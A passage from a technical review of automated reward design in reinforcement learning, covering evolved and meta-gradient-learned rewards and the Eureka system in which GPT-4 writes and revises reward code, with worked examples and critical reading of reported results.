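In the cleaning example, a shared network that encourages cleaning now scores 50 for its group, and one that discourages it scores 0. No player can take advantage of a neighbour with a more generous reward, because everyone in the group has the same one. The policies still compete, but they learn from a reward that was selected for the group's success. The constant reshuffling also requires a reward network to work with many different policies.

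The results were as follows.

| Grouping | Reward network | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | none | total score near 0 | about 400 |
| random | one per agent | no better | moderately better |
| cooperators together | none | no better | no better |
| cooperators together | one per agent | very high | very high |
| random | shared by the group | very high | very high |

Putting cooperators together did nothing by itself, so the agents also needed an intrinsic reward. The shared networks did about as well as a hand-designed reward based on dislike of inequality. These results are for the retrospective version. The prospective version was generally worse and less stable, probably because its inputs mean little until the agents have learned to predict their own rewards. In Harvest, it also led to more fines and less equal scores.

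Evolution produced different networks in the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two hidden units had almost no influence. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a simple pleasure in other players' rewards. In Harvest, both units had large weights of opposite sign. Such a network can reward success up to a point and penalize it beyond that. For example, if $x$ is the players' recent harvest, $\max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x - 10)$ rises until $x$ reaches 10 and then falls. Such a reward would discourage overpicking, though Wang and colleagues do not show that their networks have this exact shape.

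The designers scored reward networks by the whole group's success, so the fitness already favored cooperation and the altruism did not come from selfish selection alone. The experiment also introduced the shared network and the group score together. Testing a population in which each agent had its own reward network, scored by the group's total, would have helped to separate their effects. The agents knew exactly what the others had earned, which is rarely possible outside a simulation.

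A population's rewards can also keep changing without an outside fitness measure, as in Ackley and Littman's world. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulated creatures gave up a behaviour that harmed their survival, although their rewards had at first encouraged it.

### Curiosity programs

In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) searched for rewards that can change while the agent learns. Each candidate is a program of up to seven parts, which can include memory, arithmetic and neural networks that train during the agent's life. The reward for reaching a place can therefore fall as the place becomes familiar. The parts adapt to their input, so the same program can run on images from a grid world or on the joint angles of a robot.

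After discarding duplicates and programs that could not work, the team had about 52,000 candidates. Each program's fitness was the number of different cells an agent visited in a simple grid world. A model predicted each program's score from the parts it contained, and the team usually tried the most promising ones next. The search did not use mutation. The team tested 26,000 programs in 13 days of GPU time, or about 44 seconds each. Running the whole search in the hardest environments would have taken decades of GPU time.

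The best program, which the team called FAST, has only five parts. A network learns to predict the agent's action from the state that follows it. At every step, the agent's reward is the difference between the network's predictions for the old state and the new one. Since the network is in effect learning to imitate the agent, the reward is high when the agent moves between states where it tends to act differently. Of the 16 best programs, 13 were versions of FAST. The other three were versions of a program that was hard to interpret, and a colleague suggested to the team what it computed.

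A separate search, over 2,500 formulas in a game about landing a spacecraft, looked for a way to combine the curiosity reward $i_t$ with the task reward $r_t$. The winner was

$$\hat{r}_t = \frac{(1 + i_t - t/T)\, i_t + (t/T)\, r_t}{1 + i_t},$$

where $T$ is the length of the agent's life. At the start this equals $i_t$, and by the end, if $i_t$ is small, it is almost exactly $r_t$. The agent explores first and turns to the task gradually.

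Alet and colleagues then tested the 16 best programs on two simulated robots, with lifetimes 200 times as long as in the grid world. The ranges below cover one standard deviation on either side of the average score.

| Curiosity reward | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random | −95 to −40 | 319 to 525 |
| Found by search | 68 to 80 | 589 to 651 |
| Designed by researchers | 67 to 99 | 628 to 693 |

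The programs found in the grid world clearly beat the simple baselines and did not differ significantly from published methods. Rewards found by search rarely transfer this broadly, but each program was run only twice on each robot.

### How much freedom to give the search

Enlarging the set of possible rewards cannot lower the best fitness available and may raise it, but it makes the best reward harder to find. An expression with three full layers of two-input operations has seven operations and eight leaves. With five kinds of operation and eight variables, there are $5^7 \times 8^8$ such expressions, or about 1.3 trillion, before counting any constants. Google's searches trained about 1,000 agents each. The space a team can search therefore depends heavily on how much compute each evaluation takes.

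| Search | What it chooses | One evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | up to seven numbers | 5 million steps, about 12 hours |
| Pong | three zeros or ones | at least 1 million steps |
| Shared social rewards | 14 network weights | at least 4 million steps |
| Curiosity programs | up to seven program parts | about 44 seconds of GPU time |

The curiosity search could use a large search space because the team found an environment that needed little compute and whose results carried over to more demanding ones. Without such an environment, the compute budget may only allow a search over a few numbers in a hand-written formula. Niekum's experiment suggests that extra inputs don't necessarily make a search impractical, but its grid world also took very little compute to run.

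Richer forms of reward are not always harder to read. A weighted sum is the easiest form to read, yet the navigation formula seems to reward loitering, and the survival weights varied fiftyfold with the learning algorithm. FAST contains a neural network but can be explained in a few sentences. The social reward's 14 numbers are few enough to print, but Wang and colleagues could interpret only the second layer, because random grouping left the first-layer weights more or less arbitrary. Reading a reward is most useful when someone also simplifies it and works out the best policy under it.

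Some recent systems also let the reward's structure change during training. *EvoRS* (2026) represents the reward as a graph of executable parts. At regular intervals, it checks how the reward scores the current policy's responses. If it finds a problem, it compares several repaired versions and chooses one.

The forms also differ in how they respond to small changes. Changing one operation in a tree or program can alter the reward everywhere, so Alet and colleagues found their space hard to search step by step. A slight change to a weight usually changes the reward only slightly, which makes mutation more dependable and lets researchers calculate which direction of change would improve fitness.

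## Learning a reward by gradient

When a reward depends smoothly on its parameters, the outer loop can calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect fitness. It then moves all the parameters in the direction that raises fitness, without having to compare many candidates. A reward affects fitness only through what the agent learns from it, so the calculation has to differentiate through the agent's learning step. Researchers call the resulting gradient a meta-gradient.

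Sorg and colleagues (2010) used this kind of gradient for agents that choose actions by planning. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) derived one for agents that learn, in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*.

### From reward to policy to task return

A policy-gradient agent has a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network. After taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, it changes them by

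$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \, G^{\text{ex+in}} \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The gradient on the right is the direction that makes the action more likely, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $G^{\text{ex+in}}$ is the return from step $t$ onward, computed from the task reward plus $\lambda$ times an intrinsic reward $r_\eta$ with parameters $\eta$. The update therefore makes actions followed by a high return more likely.

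Fitness is the average task return of the updated policy, $J^{\text{ex}}(\theta')$. The intrinsic reward isn't part of that return, so $\eta$ matters only because it changes $\theta'$. The chain rule joins the two effects:

$$\nabla_\eta J^{\text{ex}} = \nabla_{\theta'} J^{\text{ex}} \; \nabla_\eta \theta'.$$

The first factor is an ordinary policy gradient, using the task reward alone. For the second, only the intrinsic part of the return depends on $\eta$, which leaves

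$$\nabla_\eta \theta' = \alpha \lambda \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{i-t} \, \nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_i, a_i) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Multiplying the factors compares the direction that makes $a_t$ more likely with the direction that improves the task return. The update raises the intrinsic rewards that followed $a_t$ if the two directions agree and lowers them if they conflict.

The algorithm alternates between updating the policy to collect more of both rewards and updating the intrinsic reward to increase the task return. Strictly, computing the first factor requires a new episode played with the updated policy. Zheng and colleagues instead reuse the old episode and weight each action by how much more or less likely it has become, which corrects for the change in policy.

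In this basic form, the outer loop gets no learning signal if the agent never earns any task reward, because the first factor is then zero. Population-based search has the same problem unless one of its candidate rewards happens to produce a success.

### One parameter, worked through

Suppose the corridor robot is one step from the door and the episode ends after its next move. Going through the door gives a task reward of 1. Stepping back gives no task reward but a badly chosen intrinsic reward of $\eta = 1.4$. The policy has a single parameter, $\theta$, and the robot goes through the door with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$, which is 0.5 at $\theta = 0$.

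The robot's average internal reward is $p + (1-p)\eta$, and the slope of this with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)(1-\eta)$. With a step size of 4, the first update gives

$$\theta' = 0 + 4 \times 0.25 \times (1 - 1.4) = -0.4,$$

and the chance of taking the door falls to 0.401. For the meta-gradient, the first factor is $0.401 \times 0.599 \approx 0.240$ and the second is $-4 \times 0.25 = -1$. Their product is −0.240, so a bonus 0.1 higher would have cost about 2.4 more percentage points of success. With a step size of 2 for the reward, the bonus falls by 0.48. The next two rounds work the same way.

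| Update | Bonus for stepping back | Chance of taking the door afterwards | Corrected bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 40% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 42% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 55% | −0.03 |

After one correction, the bonus is below 1, so the door is the better choice again and the robot starts learning to choose it. An evolutionary search would have trained several robots with different bonuses to find that a lower bonus works better.

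The gradient keeps changing the reward even after the reward is good enough. A lower bonus always makes the next policy update larger in the right direction, so the bonus keeps falling, though more and more slowly as the robot settles on the door. The reward networks in the 2018 study can only give values between −1 and 1, which limits how far rewards can move in this way.

### Results on Atari games and simulated robots

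Zheng and colleagues first tested the method on 15 Atari games. Their reward network takes the screen as input and outputs a number for every action. Based on the layer sizes they list, it has about 1.7 million weights, compared with 14 in the evolved reward for Cleanup and Harvest.

Agents with a learned reward beat agents with only the game score on all 15 games, and by more than 10% on nine of them. But the team tried several values of two extra settings and reported the best results, while the score-only agents kept their default settings. Some of the smaller gains may come from that tuning.

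The second test used the same settings for all five simulated robots. The researchers made the task reward sparser by delivering it only every 20 steps. Learned rewards clearly helped on four robots and hurt on the fifth, the four-legged Ant. They also trained policies on the learned reward alone. These policies did about as well as those trained on both rewards on three robots, worse on one and better on another, so the learned reward contained most of what the agent needed to know about the task.

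### Rewards learned over whole lifetimes

Looking one update ahead gives no credit to a reward whose benefits come later. Zheng and colleagues tried to correct this in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, the 2020 study that used lifetime return as the fitness. Their reward is a recurrent network, which has a memory, and it receives everything the agent has observed, done and earned since the start of its life. The agent trains only on the network's output. Every life begins with a new random policy, so only the reward network carries over from one life to the next.

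The meta-gradient has the same form as before, with the lifetime return in place of the task return:

$$\nabla_\eta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ G_t^{\text{life}} \; \nabla_{\theta_t} \log \pi_{\theta_t}(a_t \mid s_t) \; \nabla_\eta \theta_t \right].$$

Here $\theta_t$ depends on $\eta$ through every policy update so far, and a life can contain thousands of updates. The researchers differentiated through only five at a time. To account for later effects, they trained another network to estimate the task reward over the rest of the life.

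They examined what the learned rewards encoded in four grid worlds. In one, a hidden goal stays in the same place for an agent's lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward led agents to places they hadn't visited until they found the goal, then straight back to it in each later episode. Two standard novelty bonuses, by contrast, kept encouraging exploration after the agent found the goal.

In another world, the agent can go to one of three objects per episode. Object B is never worth having, while A and C have values that differ between lives. The learned reward led agents to try A and C once each, return to the better one and avoid B. The reward network's memory carried this information from one episode to the next, which the policy could not do. A third world adds a key, worth nothing in itself, that the agent needs to open any of three boxes. Agents trained on the task reward never learned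 to open one, while agents with the learned reward came close to the best possible exploration.

The fourth world swapped the values of A and C every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward turned negative for the object that was still the better choice. This made the agent's behaviour more random, and the agent adapted faster after the swap. The negative reward would look like a mistake to someone who didn't know the schedule, and it presumably would be one if the swaps came at irregular times.

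### Transfer to other learners and other controls

The 2020 study's learned rewards carried over from actor-critic, a policy-gradient method, to Q-learning. They also still worked when the researchers reversed the movement actions (left for right, up for down) or added four diagonal moves. The reward could transfer because it responded to changes in the agent's situation, not to the actions that caused them.

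Zheng and colleagues compared the learned reward with two methods that pass on a policy instead. One, RL², did better when nothing changed, because its agents already knew how to move around, while agents with the learned reward started from random behaviour. With the controls reversed, both policy methods did poorly. These transfer tests used the three-object world, a 5×5 room with episodes of at most ten steps, and changed only the agent's actions and learning algorithm, so they are weak evidence about larger changes, such as different physics.

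To learn these rewards, the team ran 64 lives in parallel and updated the reward 200,000 times. In the three-object world, a life lasts at most 500 steps and each update covers 20, so learning the reward took at least half a million lives of experience.

### Differentiating at the end of learning

Another approach skips the individual updates and asks how the fully trained policy would change if the reward did. At the learner's optimum $\theta^*$, the slope of its objective $J$ is zero. A small change in the reward moves the optimum to wherever the slope is zero again, which gives

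$$\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \eta} = -\left[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} J\right]^{-1} \nabla^2_{\theta\eta} J.$$

The matrix in brackets, the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of policy parameters. Even for a small policy with 10,000 parameters, that is 100 million entries, and estimating them from an agent's experience takes a great deal of data and computation.

Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the Hessian by adding a penalty for policies that fall short of the optimum, which requires only first derivatives. They also add a bonus for random behaviour, which guarantees a unique best policy, and gradually reduce it. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that the method converges to a point where the meta-gradient is zero. Their bound on the experience required grows as $\epsilon^{-10}$,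 where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving the error could take about 1,000 times as much experience. If the bonus stays fixed, halving the error could take only 8 times as much, but the method then solves a slightly different problem.

A potential-based shaping reward does not change the optimum, so this gradient provides no signal for adding one, however much it would speed up learning. The same is true of any reward whose only benefit is to help an agent that would otherwise run out of time.

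### When to use a gradient and when a population

A gradient computed from one agent's experience shows how to change every parameter of the reward, while a population-based search produces only one score per trained candidate. This makes gradients attractive for rewards with many parameters. With a population, however, a reward can be evaluated over a complete training run instead of the next few updates.

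Learning a reward by gradient also requires the reward's parameters to be continuous, so the search cannot change a plus sign to a multiplication sign in a formula. The fitness score does not have to be differentiable, since policy gradients can work with any score for an episode, but the algorithm needs a record of the actions that led to the score.

Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study a case where it does not. Their example is a program that tests computer networks for weaknesses, which a client might run on a private network and report only a final score. They imitated this with four simulated robots, training each under normal physics and scoring it under 25 altered versions, such as ones with different masses or friction. CMA-ES, the evolutionary optimizer from Google's navigation work,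 adjusted a bonus that depended on the robot's state and actions.

On the one-legged Hopper, the evolved rewards raised the average score under new physics from 622 to 1,674. Ordinary training on all the altered versions, which requires full access to them, reached 1,260, but it beat the evolved rewards on two of the other three robots. The full search ran for 100 generations of 60 candidates, each trained for 81,920 steps. That is about 490 million steps in all, compared with 50 million for ordinary training on the altered versions.

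Each generation also started from the best policy of the previous one, so part of the gain could come from repeatedly selecting lucky policies, as Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge. They propose testing this by repeating the search with an unchanged reward.

Recent methods depend less on a differentiable learner. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) notes that the 2018 update works only for policy-gradient agents, and derives a simpler one that needs only recordings of the agent's behaviour. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) also estimates a gradient from recorded behaviour, and assumes that the learner's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Bahrpeyma describes a system in which a second reinforcement-learning agent sets the reward and learns from the first agent's task return.

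Designers can also keep a hand-written shaping reward and use a gradient only to set its weight. Bahrpeyma traces this approach to work from 2020, motivated by the concern that people may translate their knowledge into numbers badly, in which case applying their shaping reward in full does harm.

### A learned reward on a real humanoid

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Humanoid Robot Locomotion Control*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a one-update meta-gradient to teach walking to a Unitree G1, a 1.32-metre humanoid with 29 joints. The reward network can use information from the simulator that the policy lacks, such as a map of the ground's height around the robot.

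The fitness is the return under a hand-written reward, minus a penalty when the learned and hand-written rewards differ on which actions are better than average. The search can therefore find a reward that trains an agent more effectively toward the hand-written goals, but any mistake in those goals carries over. A stronger penalty sped up early training. After 1,000 training steps, the score was 103.6 with the strongest penalty and 47.1 with the weakest, but the best scores were almost equal, at 123.6 and 124.0.

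In simulation, the robot learned a stable walk sooner than with the hand-written reward. Lu and colleagues estimate that the trained policy used about 12% less energy, and the real robot crossed three kinds of ground without falling in 90% of trials. They give no matching success rate for a policy trained on the hand-written reward, so the trials show that the policy transfers to a real robot but not that the learned reward improved the success rate.

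### Learning the update rule instead

Meta-gradients can also tune other parts of a learner. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) lists discount factors and additional training tasks, along with intrinsic rewards, among the parts researchers have tuned this way. The most ambitious version learns the update rule, the procedure that turns experience into changes in the policy.

*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from Google DeepMind. Each environment keeps its usual reward. A neural network receives the agent's rewards and predictions and computes the loss that the agent minimizes. Many agents in different environments share this network, and a meta-gradient adjusts it to improve their performance. The team trained one version on 57 Atari games and another on 103 environments. The learned rules matched or outperformed existing algorithms on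 several benchmarks and also worked well in environments not used in training.

Learned rewards and learned update rules overlap. Zheng and colleagues class their 2020 method with learned update rules, since a reward network that receives the agent's whole history controls much of how the agent learns. In practice, the two differ in what a researcher can reuse. A learned reward can train an agent with a different algorithm, as the Q-learning test showed, whereas a learned update rule replaces the algorithm and can work with whatever reward a new task supplies.

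Update rules can also be searched for with either gradients or populations. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, evolve the rules as program code, which has no gradient to follow. A language model writes the variations, and each candidate needs 25 training runs, five in each of five environments. One generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs.

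## Eureka: a language model writes and revises reward code

Genetic programming edits a reward formula at random, and a gradient can adjust a reward's numbers but not its structure. A language model that can program can instead read the reward code and a record of how training went, then write a new version. Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues at NVIDIA and three American universities built Eureka, a search of this kind, in 2023, and researchers compare most later systems like it with Eureka.

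### From a task description to a reward

One run of Eureka works as follows.

1. OpenAI's GPT-4 receives a task description, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and the source code that computes what the robot observes. A script leaves out the rest of the simulator's code, including any existing reward.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently of one another. Each program returns the total reward and the value of every term in it.
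3. Each program that runs without errors trains one policy from scratch with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm.
4. The task's fitness function scores each policy, for example by how fast the humanoid moves forward.
5. The highest-scoring program goes back into the prompt with a text summary of its training, and GPT-4 writes 16 revised programs.
6. After five rounds, the search returns the best program from any round.

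The prompt gives general tips, such as using exponentials to keep each term within a fixed range, but no sample rewards or advice about the particular task.

GPT-4 writes 16 programs at a time, which protects the search against bugs. If each program had a 50% chance of crashing, all 16 would crash only about once in 65,000 batches. At least one program in the first batch ran on every task tested.

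Scoring the trained policies also gives some protection against a bad task description. The official description of the DoorCloseInward task calls for opening a closed door, and the team gave it to GPT-4 unchanged. A reward that follows a wrong description trains a policy with low fitness, so that reward is unlikely to survive the round.

### Four hundred training runs per task

The team repeated the whole search five times for each task and kept the best result. With five rounds of 16 programs in each search, that makes

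$$5 \times 5 \times 16 = 400$$

training runs per task, or 11,600 for the 29 tasks in the main experiments, less any programs that crashed. Evaluating the final reward took five more runs per task. Google's reward searches had trained up to 1,000 agents to choose three or four weights, so 400 is a modest number for a search over whole programs.

Each of the five searches took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. They were this fast because NVIDIA's simulator, Isaac Gym, runs on the GPU and can make policy learning up to a thousand times faster. In a slower simulator, the same search could take months.

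Later studies have often run Eureka with other language models and smaller budgets. *RF-Agent* (2026) kept 16 programs per round but switched to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, because GPT-4 was expensive and no longer a common choice. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) used the much newer GPT-6 Astra but ran only two rounds of two programs, four candidates in all. A score reported for Eureka in a later paper may come from a search a hundredth the size of the original.

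### Reward reflection

With only a fitness score, the language model can rank the programs but can't tell why one failed. Eureka therefore adds a step called reward reflection. At about ten points during training, it records the average value of every reward term, the fitness and the episode length. The next prompt lists these values, along with the maximum, mean and minimum of each quantity.

The prompt also explains how to use them. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward. If a term hardly changes during training, the agent can't improve it, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop the term. If one term is much larger than the others, GPT-4 should rescale it to a suitable range.

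The main example in *Eureka* is a simulated five-fingered hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. One version of the reward went through three kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | $e^{-20d}$ | $e^{-30d}$ |
| A formula | $m$ | $e^{-10m}$ |
| A new term | none | a penalty $P$ on rotation speed |

Here $d$ is zero when the object has the right orientation and grows as it turns away, and $m$ is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip. With new weights on the terms, the reward became

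$$R = 0.5\,e^{-30d} + 0.3\,e^{-10m} - 0.2\,P.$$

The new constant makes the reward stricter. When the object is about 52 degrees from its target, the first term now gives 0.22 before weighting, down from 0.37. The new formula corrects a mistake in the old reward, which added $m$ itself and so gave the hand a higher reward for keeping its fingers away from the object.

The new term contains a mistake of its own. With $\omega$ for the object's rotation speed, the code computes

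$$P = e^{-5(\omega - 0.5)} \quad \text{if } \omega > 0.5, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

This penalty is largest just above the threshold and shrinks as the object spins faster, from 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 to 0.0006 at a speed of 2. The hand can therefore avoid it by spinning the object quickly.

The same mistake appears in a second example, for which Ma and colleagues print the full exchange. The first reward had only the rotation term. Its value stayed between 0.30 and 0.34 for nearly all of training, while consecutive successes climbed from 0.83 to 8.83. According to the prompt's advice, a term this flat needed attention. But the hand gets a new target after every success, so it probably spent much of its time far from the target however skilled it became. GPT-4 kept the term and added what it described as a penalty on large rotation speeds, but the penalty fell from 0.37 at a speed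 of 5.1 to almost zero at 6.

The score still rose, from 9.29 to 10.43. Each score came from a single training run, so some of the increase could be luck, and a narrow penalty may have helped in a way that GPT-4 didn't describe. A higher score is evidence that the whole program trains a better policy, but not that each term has the effect described in its comment.

The numbers were easier to use on the humanoid running task, where the speed term had grown to about 204 while the posture term stayed near 3.3. Both terms were exponentials, and GPT-4 changed the scaling inside them. At the same speed and height, this reduces the ratio between the two terms from about 60 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. GPT-4 also added a penalty for using energy. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

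The summary does not describe how the robot moves, and a humanoid that hops may produce much the same numbers as one that runs. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues had a person write the feedback instead. *RDA* (2026) adds a model that looks at images of the trained agent, and names this as its main difference from Eureka.

### In what sense the search is evolutionary

Eureka has selection and inheritance, and GPT-4 makes the mutations. GPT-4 can change one constant or replace the whole reward function, and it bases each change on the training record instead of choosing at random.

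But Eureka keeps only one program each round, compared with four in the corridor search, so each of its five independent searches follows a single line of descent. Eureka also has no crossover.

Among classical methods, Eureka most closely resembles an evolution strategy with one parent and 16 offspring, in which the best offspring replaces the parent even if it is worse. Eureka stores the best program found so far and returns it at the end, but each new round starts from the best program in the latest batch. To save space, the prompt includes only that program and its summary. A search can therefore move away from a good reward, and GPT-4 may repeat a change that failed two rounds earlier.

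Keeping a single winner also makes the search sensitive to luck. Suppose 16 rewards are equally good and their scores differ only by chance in training. On average, the highest score will be almost 1.8 standard deviations above the true value, and the next 16 programs will all build on the reward that received it.

Several later methods keep more candidates than Eureka, but it is not clear that this helps. When Li and colleagues gave each method 128 candidates on ten two-handed tasks, Eureka averaged 79% success, while REvolve, which keeps a population, averaged 66%. However, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compared reward-writing methods on four sets of robot tasks, ranked REvolve ahead of Eureka.

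### Results on 29 simulated tasks

The main experiments covered 29 tasks and ten kinds of robot. Nine of the tasks came with Isaac Gym and included balancing a pole, hovering a quadcopter and making a humanoid run. The other 20 used a pair of five-fingered hands for jobs such as stacking blocks, catching an object or pouring from a kettle.

The team compared Eureka with three alternatives:

- the human reward, which the researchers who designed each task had written and published with it
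- the sparse reward, which uses the fitness function itself
- L2R, an earlier method in which a language model fills in a template and sets the parameters of ready-made reward terms

The team used each final reward to train five new policies, with the same algorithm and settings every time. Each policy's score was its best result across ten checkpoints during training, and the team averaged the five scores. Retraining removes much of the luck that helped a reward get selected in the search.

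Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed the human reward on 83% of the tasks, or 24 of 29. That count seems to include ties, because they write in the detailed results that Eureka exceeded or was on par with the human reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, which also adds up to 24.

The other headline figure is an average normalized improvement of 52%. For each task, the normalized score is

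$$\frac{\text{Eureka} - \text{sparse}}{|\text{human} - \text{sparse}|},$$

so the human reward scores 1 whenever it beats the sparse one. The team limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, because a few were extremely high. One reward for opening a cabinet had a normalized score of 11.98, for example.

This measure gives a lot of weight to tasks where the human reward did badly. If the sparse reward never succeeds, going from 10% success to 20% counts as a 100% improvement, while going from 60% to 70% counts as 17%. The gap is smaller in plain success rates. For the 20 two-handed tasks, *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists averages of 55.3% for Eureka, 45.9% for the human rewards, 24.4% for L2R and 10.4% for the sparse reward. Eureka's lead over the human rewards is about 9 percentage points, or a fifth more successes.

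L2R kept up with Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole but fell far behind on complex ones. L2R's searches were smaller, with five runs of 16 rewards, but Eureka was already ahead after its first round, when both had tried the same number of rewards. The team had even built L2R's ready-made terms from parts of the human rewards where possible. L2R probably fell behind because it can only combine terms that someone has already written.

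Further tests suggest that Eureka doesn't depend on one model or simulator. It scored lower with the weaker GPT-3.5 but still matched or beat the human-written rewards on most Isaac Gym tasks. In the MuJoCo simulator, whose humanoid has a different set of observations, the humanoid reached a forward speed of 7.68 with Eureka's reward, compared with 5.92 with the official one.

### Removing evolution or reflection

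To test whether the later rounds were useful, Ma and colleagues compared two rounds of 16 candidates with one round of 32. The two rounds produced better rewards on both sets of tasks. The team concludes that evolution is indispensable to Eureka's final performance, but they did not compare a full run, which has 80 candidates, with a single round of 80.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares one round of 80 rewards with five rounds of 16, all written by Claude Opus 5, on ten robot-arm tasks. The success rates differed by only 1 percentage point. On the three hardest tasks, the single round was ahead by 4 points, which could be due to chance.

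With a total of only 16 candidates, splitting them into rounds had no clear effect on seven of the ten tasks. On the other three, a single round did worst. Feedback therefore seems most useful when the task is hard and there are few candidates. Newer models may need feedback less, because more of their first attempts work, but the study did not vary the model.

The other ablation removed reward reflection. GPT-4 still received information on how the fitness changed during training, but not the values of the separate reward terms. The average normalized score on the nine Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger drops on the more complex robots. For this test the team averaged over the independent searches, whereas the main results use the best of five. The drop might have been smaller if the team had used the best search here too.

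Later evidence for reflection is also weaker. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices on nine tasks and found no clear benefit from feedback on individual reward terms. Condensing the feedback into a summary was one of only four choices that clearly helped. These results don't contradict the 28.6%, because the tasks and the language model differed from the original ones, but they make it doubtful that reflection helps as much in general.

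### Spinning a pen

The team also tried a task with no published reward to compete against. A simulated five-fingered hand had to spin a pen through a fixed pattern, over and over, without dropping it. Training took place in two stages:

1. Eureka searched for a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and the team trained a policy on the best one.
2. The team continued training that policy with the same reward, but now the targets followed a fixed sequence. Each time the pen reached one orientation, the next became the target, and reaching all of them completed one cycle.

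The resulting policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row, which Ma and colleagues describe as a first for a simulated hand of this kind. The policy from the first stage could not complete a single cycle on the new sequence, and neither could a policy trained on that sequence from scratch with the same reward.

These comparisons show that the order of training was essential. People chose that order and the sequence of orientations, while Eureka supplied a reward good enough for both stages. The team did not put a human-written reward through the same two stages, so the experiment leaves open whether a person could have written one that worked.

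### Does Eureka design rewards at a human level?

In Ma and colleagues' experiments, Eureka's rewards usually trained better policies than the rewards published with the benchmarks. This supports a narrower claim than the "human-level reward design" they describe. The published rewards are a meaningful standard because experts wrote them for these tasks, but those experts may have stopped once their rewards worked reasonably well. In a survey that Ma and colleagues cite, 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal.

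Eureka could test up to 400 rewards per task on the same fitness function that was later used to compare its reward with the human one. The human rewards were not tuned this way during the experiment. The comparison would have been fairer if an expert had also had 400 training runs, or if those runs had been used to tune the constants in the human reward.

An example from *Eureka* suggests that tuning alone can make a large difference. In some experiments, the search started from the human reward instead of from nothing. For a task where one hand throws an object to the other, the human reward and Eureka's first revision simplify to

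$$R_{\text{human}} = e^{-10x - 0.2\theta}, \qquad R_{\text{Eureka}} = e^{-12.5x - 0.1\theta},$$

where $x$ is the object's distance from its target position and $\theta$ is its angle from the target orientation. Only two constants differ, yet success went from 33% to 64%. Some of that may be luck in training. GPT-4's explanation was also wrong about both constants: it promised to make the reward more sensitive to rotation and to leave the distance term alone, but it halved the first constant and raised the second. An ordinary numerical search could have found the same reward.

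In the kettle task, the human reward had a more serious weakness. Once both hands were close to their handles, it added $0.5 - 2D$, where $D$ is the distance from the kettle's spout to the bucket. This term was negative if the spout was more than 0.25 metres away, so the reward dropped just as the hands got into position. Eureka's revision added $5 - 10D$ instead, which stays positive up to 0.5 metres, and also softened the penalties for the hands' distance from the handles. Success rose from 11% to 91%. On every task in this experiment, starting Eureka from the human reward gave better results than either the human reward alone or ordinary Eureka. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at knowing which quantities matter but less good at combining them.

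The human rewards had an advantage in these experiments because the benchmarks' designers had tuned PPO's settings to work well with them, and Eureka had to use the same settings. Policies trained on Eureka's rewards learned faster on average than those trained on human rewards, but less smoothly, which the team attributes to the mismatch between Eureka's rewards and the settings. Eureka might have done better still with settings tuned for its own rewards.

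GPT-4 may have seen the human rewards during training, but copying them probably doesn't explain most of Eureka's gains, because its rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones. Both benchmarks also came out around or after the cutoff for GPT-4's training data, although tasks such as humanoid running are older.

All the tasks also came with a fitness function that someone else had written. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) criticizes Eureka for this, because Eureka can improve a reward but cannot define good performance. A human expert designing a reward for a new robot usually has to define it first. Ma and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and give running with a stable gait as an example of a goal that is hard to express as a formula.

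## Spending fewer training runs on the search

Eureka could use 400 training runs per task because its simulator was very fast. In many settings, each run takes much longer. When Li and colleagues searched for rewards on ten two-handed tasks, training and scoring one candidate took about an hour on average, and more than two hours on the kettle task. At that rate, 128 candidates need about 128 hours of training per task. Later methods are therefore designed to choose the next reward more carefully, or to use little compute to identify rewards that aren't worth a full run.

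### One step that every search repeats

Li and colleagues describe all these searches as repetitions of the same step:

$$R_n \sim g\big(\text{task},\ \phi(H_{n-1})\big), \qquad H_n = H_{n-1} \text{ plus the pair } \big(R_n,\ F(A(R_n))\big).$$

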